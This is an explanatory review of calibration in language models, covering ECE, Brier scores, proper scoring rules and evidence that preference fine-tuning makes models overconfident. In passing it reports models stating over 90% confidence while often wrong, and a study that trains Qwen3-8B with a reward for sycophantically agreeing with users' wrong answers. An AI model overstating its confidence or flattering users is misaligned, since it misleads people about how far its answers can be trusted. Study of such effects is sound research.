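# Restoring the calibration that language models lose in preference fine-tuning

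## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue the text it is given. People ask these models about medicine, law and many other subjects. Some of the answers are wrong, so it matters whether a model's confidence in an answer indicates how likely that answer is to be right. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

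A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 10% of the days when she forecasts a 10% chance of rain, on 70% of the days when she forecasts 70%, and so on. Meteorologists have checked forecasts this way for about a century. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace the reliability diagram, which plots how often an event happened against its forecast probability, to weather tables from 1920.

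A language model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. If fewer are right, it is overconfident, and if more are right, it is underconfident. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that calibration is a property of a set of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong and neither outcome matches 70%. A model can be calibrated without being accurate. For example, a model that always has 30% confidence and is right 30% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

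### The stages of training

A model's calibration depends on its training, and several studies report that fine-tuning on human preferences makes models overconfident.

The first stage of training produces a base model, which learns only to predict text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and training raises the probability of the token that did come next. A base model isn't specifically trained to answer questions, so it may follow a question with a list of more questions.

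Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same next-token training on examples, typically questions paired with good answers. The model learns the form of a helpful reply.

Preference fine-tuning comes next. People, or a model standing in for them, pick the better of two responses to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model and instead trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

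Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running a program against tests. RLVR doesn't use anyone's preferences, so it is not preference fine-tuning, but released models have often had both. This makes it hard to tell which kind of training caused a loss of calibration when comparing a base model with its released version. A cleaner design compares versions of one model saved at different stages. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with SFT only, and one with SFT followed by DPO.

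### Three readings of confidence

"The model's confidence" can mean any of three quantities. Suppose someone asks a model to pick the capital of Australia from four options: (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne, (D) Perth. The figures below are hypothetical.

The answer probability is the probability that the model's output distribution gives to an answer. Suppose a model about to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter puts 0.60 on B, 0.16 on A, 0.03 on C and 0.01 on D, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, divide each letter's probability by the total for all four, which gives B 0.60 / 0.80 = 75%. The probability of a free-text answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it applies to only one wording. "Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra"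 get different values even though they mean the same thing.

Sampled confidence is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer in meaning, so it doesn't depend on how the answer is worded. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 responses to each question without altering the model's probabilities. For free-text answers, they used a second language model to group responses that meant the same. They took the largest group's share as the confidence and marked that group's answer right or wrong. If 41 of 50 responses to the Australian question give "Canberra" in some phrasing and 9 give "Sydney", sampled confidence is 82%.

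Stated confidence is what the model writes out: "Canberra. I am 95% sure." It can also be a phrase, such as "almost certainly".

So the same model has confidences of 75%, 82% and 95% on the same question, and all three are measured correctly. The answer probability describes the choice of one letter after one prompt. Sampled confidence adds up the probability of every way of saying "Canberra". The written "95" is text that the model produced because it was a likely continuation, and nothing in the design of a language model ties that number to the probability of "Canberra". The literature mostly uses the same division. For example, *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the methods that need no extra training into probability-based, consistency-based and verbalized confidence.

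Fixing one reading therefore may not fix the others. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the model's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) by one fitted number. Applying it to the four letters above can bring 75% down to 65%, but it does not change the written sentence "I am 95% sure". Prompting or training the model to write "75%" may also leave the 50 samples unchanged. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, observe that a model can have well-calibrated probabilities and poorly calibrated statements, or the reverse. Which one matters depends on the use, since a person chatting with a model sees only the text, while software with access to the probabilities can act on them.

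The confidence that language models state is often badly wrong. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on factual questions from many languages and cultures, and most were right only 20–50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. In small fine-tuned models, stated confidence may carry almost no information about whether an answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or not. The paper cites a possible explanation from Miao and Ungar, who found that a model's internal activations encode how likely it is to be right and how confident it will claim to be along directions at right angles to each other. If that holds generally, models contain the information needed for calibrated confidence, but the confidence they state does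 not reflect it.

The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They held each answer fixed, changed only the text before it, and measured the answer's probability, averaged over tokens so that length did not matter. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt under which the model had originally produced the answer. Relative to the models' accuracy, the probabilities after the bare question were mostly too low, while those after the original prompt were too high in all 20 combinations of model and question set. A correction fitted under one prompt did not carry over to the other. A claim that the answer probability is overconfident therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt.

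### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Measuring calibration requires the model's confidence in each answer and a mark of 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. Most benchmarks already supply the mark, but developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figure in any of them.

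The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the N answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its number of answers n_b:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y:

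$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It has 90% confidence in 60 of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the first group is 75%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. Accuracy in the second group is 60%, so there is no gap. ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

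For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The first group totals 45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 = 12.6, and the second totals 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36 = 9.6. Dividing the sum, 22.2, by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.222.

If we change the first group's confidence from 90% to 75%, confidence matches accuracy in both groups and ECE falls to 0. The first group's contribution to the Brier total falls from 12.6 to 11.25, which lowers the score to 0.2085.

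The relabelling has not improved the model's discrimination, which is its ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, and 75% is still above 60%, so it stays at 0.58.

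| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% (as first given) | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 75% and 60% (relabelled) | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.58 |
| 69% and 69% (overall accuracy for every answer) | 0 | 0.2139 | 0.50 |

The last row shows how easily one can get a perfect ECE. The model is right on 69 of the 100 questions, so writing 69% beside every answer makes it perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. The Brier score does reflect this loss because, as Lane explains, it equals a reliability term (the calibration error) minus a resolution term (how far the groups differ in accuracy) plus an uncertainty term that depends only on the overall rate of right answers. In the original example, these terms are 0.0135, 0.0054 and 0.2139. Relabelling 90% as 75% removes the calibration error of 0.0135. Writing 69% everywhere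 also removes the useful resolution of 0.0054.

Xiao and colleagues give a starker example, a model that puts 25% on each option of every four-option question. If the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, the model is right a quarter of the time and its ECE is zero, even though it is useless. Its Brier score on its own answers is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, which is lower than any in the table. It scores better than a model that is right 69% of the time because the uncertainty term is smaller when 75% of the answers are wrong than when 31% are. The Brier score of a model's confidence in its own answers is therefore not a safe way to rank models of different accuracy.

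A predictor can score well on both calibration and discrimination without separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. A predictor that based its confidence only on the question's difficulty, and not on the answer it was rating, reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. It separated easy questions from hard ones but gave every answer to a given question the same confidence.

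### Where ECE misleads

ECE depends on where the bins fall. Suppose 50 answers have 52% confidence and 31 of them are right, while another 50 have 58% confidence and 24 are right. With ten bins, all 100 share the bin from 50% to 60%, mean confidence and accuracy are both 55%, and ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into different bins, confidence and accuracy differ by 10 points in each, and ECE is 0.10.

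Tiny changes in confidence can also cause large jumps in ECE. If a model gives 100 answers with 50% confidence and half are right, its ECE is 0. If its confidence then drops to 49.9% on the right answers and rises to 50.1% on the wrong ones, a bin boundary at 50% would put all the right answers in one bin and all the wrong ones in the next, raising ECE to 0.501.

Small samples push ECE up. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers at 70% confidence usually won't get exactly seven right, and the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin will average about 0.11 by chance alone. With a thousand answers, the average gap is about 0.01. The same model therefore looks worse on a small test set, and the bins with the fewest answers are the noisiest. This matters in practice for models that report 90% or more nearly all the time, because their lower bins are almost empty.

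Differences in accuracy can also distort comparisons of calibration between models, including a model before and after fine-tuning. If a model has the same confidence q in every answer and its accuracy a is lower than that, ECE is simply q − a. Two models that both report 90% confidence throughout, one right 60% of the time and the other 80%, have ECEs of 0.30 and 0.10 and Brier scores of 0.33 and 0.17, even though their confidence is identical. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and reports the same pattern in real models. Over 40 comparisons between pairs of models, the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE had a correlation of −0.67. The paper's simplest remedy is to keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, which makes their accuracy equal and typically leaves about 78% of the questions. Many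 apparent advantages in calibration then shrank, and the ranking often reversed. ECE can therefore understate a rise in confidence when fine-tuning also raises accuracy, and it can increase without any change in confidence when fine-tuning lowers accuracy.

Researchers have proposed many variants of ECE, and two of them recur in the work on fine-tuning. The ordinary version, also called confidence ECE, looks only at the model's top option. Classwise ECE checks the probability of every option. For k options, with p_j the probability that the model gives to option j,

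$$\text{classwise ECE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left|P(y=j \mid p_j) - p_j\right|\right]$$

Classwise ECE also measures errors in the probabilities a model gives to options below its first choice. A model may put 60% on its first choice and be right 60% of the time, yet put 30% on its second choice when that one is right only 10% of the time. Its confidence ECE is then 0, but its classwise ECE is not. The two measures are also on different scales. Suppose a model choosing among four options is 20 points too confident in its first choice, and the other three options share the missing 20 points. Its confidence ECE is 0.20 and its classwise ECE is (0.20 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.10, though both figures describe the same error.

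SmoothECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran devised, deals with the bins. In place of hard boundaries, each answer counts toward every point t on the confidence scale, with a weight K that is greatest at the answer's own confidence and fades with distance along a bell curve of width σ. One averages the weighted differences between outcome and confidence at each point, takes the absolute value, and adds up over the scale:

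$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)\right| dt$$

Small changes in confidence now change the result only slightly. For the 100 answers at 49.9% and 50.1%, the result stays below 0.01 when σ = 0.05. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose σ from the data, while Nakkiran and colleagues fix it at 0.05 so that their figures resemble a binned ECE with bins of that width.

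The choice of estimator may matter less in practice than the attention to it suggests, at least with a reasonable number of questions. Kim and Kang had between 734 and 1,155 per setting. Changing from ten bins to SmoothECE or other estimators changed the difference in ECE between stated confidence and answer probability by at most 0.027, while changing the prompt under which they read the answer probability changed it by 0.287. In 8 of the 20 settings, the change of prompt reversed which of the two measures was better calibrated, by a margin larger than sampling error.

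### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a reported probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

The Brier score passes this test. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer is right with probability p and reports q. With probability p the answer is right and the penalty is (1 − q)²; otherwise the penalty is q². The expected penalty is

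$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on q. The first is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so honestly reporting p is the only way to minimize the total.

Replacing the squared difference between report and outcome with the absolute difference encourages overconfidence. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, her expected penalty becomes p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is linear in q, so the best report is always at one end of the scale. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%. The choice of penalty matters even more when the score is used as a training reward.

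ECE is not proper either. The model in the table that gave 69% for every answer had grounds to give its two groups different probabilities, but failing to do so did not raise its ECE. The logarithmic score, by contrast, is strictly proper. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Pretraining and SFT minimise this same loss at every token.

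## How much calibration does preference fine-tuning cost?

The claim that preference fine-tuning damages calibration began with reports on a few large models. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that the base model's answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, and that post-training (all training after the base model) made them worse. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a similar effect of RLHF in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), although adjusting a single temperature largely removed it. Later papers often treat this claim as settled. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, for example, cite only the GPT-4 report when they state that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even as accuracy improves.

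The GPT-4 comparison covers one model, one kind of question and one measure of confidence. Outsiders can't repeat it, because OpenAI has not released the base model's weights. Llama models are easier to study because Meta publishes their weights. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the answer probabilities of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters before and after RLHF. RLHF generally raised ECE and made the probabilities less useful for deciding which questions to skip. When the model skipped questions on which its confidence was low, its accuracy on the rest improved less than it had before RLHF.

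Most of that paper instead compares two measures of confidence in models that had already had RLHF. Tian and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They estimated sampled confidence from ten responses, and got stated confidence by asking each model to write a probability beside its answer. Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for sampled confidence. On TruthfulQA, both were poorly calibrated, at 0.350 and 0.445.

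There are no figures for what the same models would have stated before RLHF, so this result can't show that a model's stated confidence survives RLHF, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that.

### Sampled confidence in 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with more than 650 evaluations of models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. Most of the models had both a base version and an instruct version, post-trained to follow instructions and hold conversations.

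Nakkiran and colleagues used up to 10,000 questions from each of four sets. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, OpenMathInstruct-2 has mostly competition mathematics, TriviaQA has trivia, and SimpleQA has factual questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Every prompt began with five solved examples in one of three styles, which the model had to follow: a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer). The researchers calculated sampled confidence from 50 responses per question.

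When base models answered without a chain of thought, nearly all of them were well calibrated. If a model gave its most common answer in about 35 of 50 samples, that answer was right about 70% of the time. This held for models with fewer than a billion parameters and for the largest ones, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. It also held whether the model answered in a word or in a sentence, so variation in wording did not affect calibration.

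Many instruct models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident, meaning they repeated the same answer too often when sampled. An overconfident model might give the same answer 45 times out of 50 on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. In the worst case, a model gives the same answer all 50 times it is asked a question. Its confidence is then always 100%, so its calibration error equals the share of questions it gets wrong. The maximum possible error is therefore lower for more accurate models. Apart from that limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error among the overconfident models, so there is no sign here that better instruct models repeat themselves less.

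Models can also be miscalibrated without fine-tuning. Base models were underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out a chain of thought. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of thought for a question end in the right number and the other 20 end in various wrong ones. The most common answer is right, and if this happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100% while confidence is only 60%. Instruct models with a chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

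In a further experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues examined which base models were calibrated. They gave each of five Qwen2.5 base models a small trainable add-on, which learned to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone, whether or not those answers were right. The original model's calibration error was small where the add-on succeeded. The add-on did badly, and calibration error was high, in two cases: when the model used a chain of thought, since it then works out its answer along the way, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

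None of this isolates the effect of preference fine-tuning, because instruct models have usually been through several kinds of post-training. Comparing the three versions of Mistral-7B comes closer to isolating it. On full-sentence answers, the version trained with SFT and then DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT-only versions were better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted this from the loss that each stage minimises. Since both fine-tuned versions share the same SFT, the comparison is good evidence that DPO caused most of the miscalibration in this model. However, it covers only one 7-billion-parameter model, one preference method and sampled confidence.

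### Stated confidence before and after RLHF

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, measured stated confidence before and after the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. They trained SFT versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on 20,480 prompts, using an ordinary reward model and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm developers have most often used for this step. They asked each model before and after this training for answers and confidence scores on six question sets, once with a direct answer and once with a chain of thought, which gives twelve comparisons per model.

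In Leng and colleagues' table, ECE mostly rose after PPO for only one of the two models, although they summarise the result as a loss of calibration. For Mistral-7B, ECE rose in at least seven of the twelve comparisons, usually by less than 0.02. For Llama3-8B, it fell in nine of the twelve.

The explanation lies largely in accuracy. When stated confidence is too high at every level, adding accuracy back to ECE recovers the mean confidence, which the table does not list. (If confidence is too low at some levels, this sum slightly overstates the mean.) Five of the comparisons show what happened:

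| Model and question set | Accuracy, SFT → PPO | ECE, SFT → PPO | Approximate mean confidence, SFT → PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K, chain of thought | 54.8% → 73.9% | 0.437 → 0.257 | 98.5% → 99.6% |
| Llama3-8B, CommonsenseQA, direct | 71.8% → 76.4% | 0.208 → 0.173 | 92.6% → 93.7% |
| Llama3-8B, TruthfulQA, chain of thought | 41.7% → 41.1% | 0.444 → 0.473 | 86.1% → 88.4% |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA, direct | 77.4% → 77.5% | 0.163 → 0.177 | 93.7% → 95.2% |
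| Mistral-7B, professional knowledge, chain of thought | 45.5% → 47.6% | 0.486 → 0.478 | 94.2% → 95.4% |

In the first row, ECE fell by 0.18 even though the model became slightly more confident, because it got many more answers right. By this estimate, mean confidence rose in all twelve comparisons for Llama3-8B and in at least eleven of the twelve for Mistral-7B. On average, Llama3-8B gained about 1 point of confidence and more than 4 points of accuracy, so its ECE usually fell. Mistral-7B gained about 1 point of each, so its ECE hardly changed.

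So PPO did make these models state higher confidence, as Leng and colleagues argue. Their histograms for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, also show this. The SFT models used a wider range of scores, while the versions trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave scores near the top of the scale. But the gap between confidence and accuracy is what matters to users, and it usually shrank for Llama3-8B.

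The SFT models were already overconfident before PPO, so PPO can't account for all of the overconfidence measured after it. Their mean stated confidence was about 86% or more on every question set, including sets where they got fewer than half of the answers right. On GSM8K with direct answers, the SFT version of Llama3-8B was right 12% of the time, but its mean confidence was about 98%. AUROC ranged from about 0.50 to 0.65 for the SFT models and from 0.49 to 0.68 after PPO, so the confidence scores were often close to useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, both before and after PPO. Leng and colleagues did not test the base models, so it is unclear whether these problems began with SFT or were already present.

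### Weak and missing effects

Xiao and colleagues call poor calibration a universal issue across models and alignment methods, but Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B showed "decent calibration" in their tests, so they left it out. They worked with four poorly calibrated models. Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, Olmo 2-7B and a version of Mistral-7B had been through DPO, and Xiao and colleagues describe the fourth, Vicuna-7B, as an RLHF model.

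The confidence ECE of these four models was between 0.142 and 0.201 on a mixture of general, medical and science questions, and between 0.085 and 0.133 on a separate set of science questions. The paper aimed to test a repair, and Xiao and colleagues chose models with high error, so these figures don't estimate how much calibration a typical model loses. Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B and the official Llama-3.1-8B share a base model, so the difference between them suggests that the details of post-training matter a lot.

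A later experiment found almost no effect, but it was a weak test. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to damage Qwen3-8B's calibration by training it to be sycophantic, meaning to agree with users who are wrong. Each of 3,000 prompts contained a wrong answer and invited the model to agree. The reward was 1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting the user and 0.2 for a neutral reply, with up to 0.5 added for words such as "definitely". Training used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

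Sahoo then measured answer probabilities on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. ECE was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after it. The increase was well within the range of chance (p = 0.38). A control version, fine-tuned on correct answers, had an ECE of 0.099.

For several reasons, this result is only weak evidence. The reward was artificial and involved no human preferences. The training was short, and the model was resistant to it. Even before training, it corrected the planted mistake in two of the three prompts Sahoo sampled. The 95% interval around each ECE was about 0.05 wide, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Sahoo estimates that detecting a change of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions.

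Another problem is the starting model, which Sahoo calls a base model with raw pretrained weights. The checkpoint is Qwen3-8B, which Nakkiran and colleagues list among the instruction-tuned models. (The pretrained version has "Base" in its name.) The experiment therefore began with a model that had already been through post-training. At most, it shows that a little more training with a bad reward did not make that model's calibration much worse.

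### Does the chat format cause the miscalibration?

Researchers who compare base and instruct models usually change the prompt format as well as the weights. They normally prompt the instruct model through a chat template, which separates the user's turn from the assistant's, and give the base model plain text. Since confidence depends heavily on the prompt, the template could cause some of the apparent loss of calibration.

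Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two. They took the base and instruct versions of six open models and ran the instruct version both with and without its chat template. Without the template, it received exactly the same text as the base model. They read the probabilities of the four answer letters on MMLU questions and obtained these ECEs:

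| Model | Base | Instruct, plain text | Instruct, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Mean | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, the change in weights from post-training raised ECE by 0.131, and the template added another 0.027, about a sixth of the total increase. The template accounts for about half of the increase in Llama 3.1 but makes almost no difference in Qwen3 (4B).

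Changes in accuracy cannot explain the direction of this result, though they could in Leng and colleagues' data. Accuracy rose in all six models, by about 5 points on average including the template, which should have lowered ECE, so confidence must have risen by more than accuracy did.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering the probabilities of all four options, but the figures look like the ordinary version, which uses only the top answer. A model that always puts 100% on one option and is right 58% of the time would have an ECE of 0.42 by its top answer and 0.21 over all four options. The instruct version of Gemma 3 (4B) is right 58% of the time and has a reported ECE of 0.42, so it seems to have been almost completely certain of every answer it gave.

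The spread between models is as important as the average. Post-training and the template together raised ECE by 0.05 in Llama 3.1 (70B) and by 0.36 in Gemma 3 (4B). In each family the smaller model lost more calibration, though three pairs are too few to establish a rule. Llama 3.1 (8B), which Xiao and colleagues found decently calibrated, reached an ECE of 0.167 with its template. This is within the range of the four models they chose for poor calibration. They give no figure for Llama 3.1 and used different prompts and questions, so it isn't clear whether the two results conflict.

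This experiment can't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning, because the instruct versions had been through all the post-training that Meta, Alibaba and Google do, and the study didn't include intermediate versions to compare.

### Asking for confidence directly

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models how confident they were. For each question, they presented each of the four options separately as the answer. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a percentage it stated, and its choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

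The instruct models with a chat template had higher ECE than the base models in all 18 combinations of model and method. Their ECE averaged 0.29 against 0.10 for the probability of "true", 0.61 against 0.39 for percentages, and 0.50 against 0.34 for phrases.

These numbers are high partly because three of the four options are always wrong. A model that claims 90% confidence in every option therefore has an ECE of 0.65. The test mostly measures how readily a model endorses a wrong answer it is shown, and the figures aren't comparable with those for letter probabilities.

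The base models' letter probabilities were close to calibrated, with a mean ECE of 0.06, but their stated percentages were far off. Pretraining gives a model calibrated probabilities over answers but does not seem to give it calibrated statements about its own confidence. So when an instruct model states its confidence badly, post-training has often worsened a problem the base model already had.

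### The ownership of an answer

The same study tested whether a model is more confident in an answer when the answer appears to be its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or the user's turn, and then asked the model for its confidence.

Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's. On MMLU, average confidence was 16 points higher when measured by the probability of "true", 18 points higher when models stated a percentage and 27 points higher when they expressed confidence in phrases. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. Only one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers came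 from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared to come from the model.

The effect extends beyond multiple choice. On average, ECE rose by 0.06 to 0.18 on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without options. The effect varied by model; Qwen3 (30B), for example, showed a large effect on MMLU and very little on GSM8K.

This is the opposite of what we would expect from sycophancy, since a model that defers to its user should be more confident in the user's answer than in its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that when an answer appears in the model's own turn, the model in effect treats this as a sign that it was confident enough to give that answer.

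Two features of the design limit this interpretation. On MMLU, the experimenters inserted each of the four options into the model's turn, one after another, so the model had not chosen these answers itself. The effect might be larger or smaller for answers it did choose. The prompt's wording also changed slightly with the position, using "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other when asking for a percentage, so some of the difference may come from that change.

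The finding suggests an easy remedy, which is to paste the model's answer into a new user message before asking how confident it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that this often brings an instruct model's calibration close to that of its base model, with no retraining. It changes only the confidence elicited afterwards, not the probabilities with which the model produced its answer.

### Figures for deployed models

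Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the ownership test on GPT-5.2, a proprietary OpenAI model. When the answer was in the assistant's turn, ECE was 0.08 to 0.11 higher and average confidence was 8 to 22 points higher, depending on the method. So the bias is not limited to small open models. But these differences compare two prompts, and they don't measure how well calibrated GPT-5.2 is overall or how much calibration it lost in post-training.

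The *MSQA* results on stated confidence and the 2023 figures from Tian and colleagues for GPT-4 and Claude 2 have the same limitation, because they describe only finished models. Developers could fill the gap, but they seldom publish calibration figures.

Comparing deployed models does not help much either, because they differ in many ways. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gives an example.

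On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, that study found that answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time for GPT-4 but only 55% for GPT-3.5. The models differ in size, data and every stage of training, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences caused the gap.

The developers of most widely used models have published neither the base model nor the SFT version, so outsiders can't compare the versions from immediately before and after preference fine-tuning. Even if the base model were published, comparing it with the final model would not isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning if the later training also included RLVR. Many companies also withhold token probabilities, which is why Tian and colleagues had to estimate them from ten samples. The comparisons that best isolate preference fine-tuning therefore come from open models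 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

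## Why does preference fine-tuning raise confidence?

Base models are often well calibrated even though nobody trains them to be. To explain what preference fine-tuning changes, we first need to explain why pretraining produces calibration.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that there is an easy way to lower a miscalibrated model's training loss. Suppose that on a large set of questions a model gives its most common answer in 70% of samples, but this answer is right for only 60% of the questions. One could multiply the probability of every response that gives this answer by 0.643, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. Confidence would fall to 60%, because 0.7 × 0.643 = 0.45 and 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60. The average logarithmic loss would fall by about 0.023 per question. Next-token training minimises this loss, so it should remove the error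 if the model can learn the correction.

The same reasoning works for any confidence q and accuracy a. If we multiply the probability of the responses in question by e^δ and rescale, the average loss changes by

$$-a\,\delta + \ln\left(q\,e^{\delta} + 1 - q\right)$$

The slope of this expression at δ = 0 is q − a. If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive, so a small reduction in probability lowers the loss. If the model is underconfident, a small increase lowers it. When q equals a, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, no change of this kind can lower the loss.

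Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version for any model, any rule for sorting responses into groups (by meaning, for example) and any distribution of questions with reference answers. The model's confidence in its most probable group is perfectly calibrated if and only if no correction of this kind lowers its expected loss. The correction can differ between two questions only if the model's confidence differs between them. They also prove that a model is close to calibrated exactly when such corrections could lower its loss only a little.

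The theorem doesn't show that any real model is calibrated. That takes two further steps, for which Nakkiran and colleagues have only partial proofs.

One assumption is that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn. A theorem by Błasiok and others supports this in a simpler case. It shows that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, those corrections can't improve the best network of a slightly larger size. Real training doesn't reliably find the best network, so the theorem makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

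The other is that a language model can easily learn the correction. The correction applies to whole responses, but a model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" a less likely answer, it must lower the probability of beginning with "Paris", and perhaps also of beginning with "It's", each by the right amount. This requires an estimate of how likely each beginning is to lead to that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could make the correction from these estimates. They don't prove that models have the estimates, or that training would produce the circuit. A lack of such estimates would explain why base models were miscalibrated when they used a chain of thought.

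The argument also requires questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions. The argument applies to the answers a model gives, not the confidence it states.

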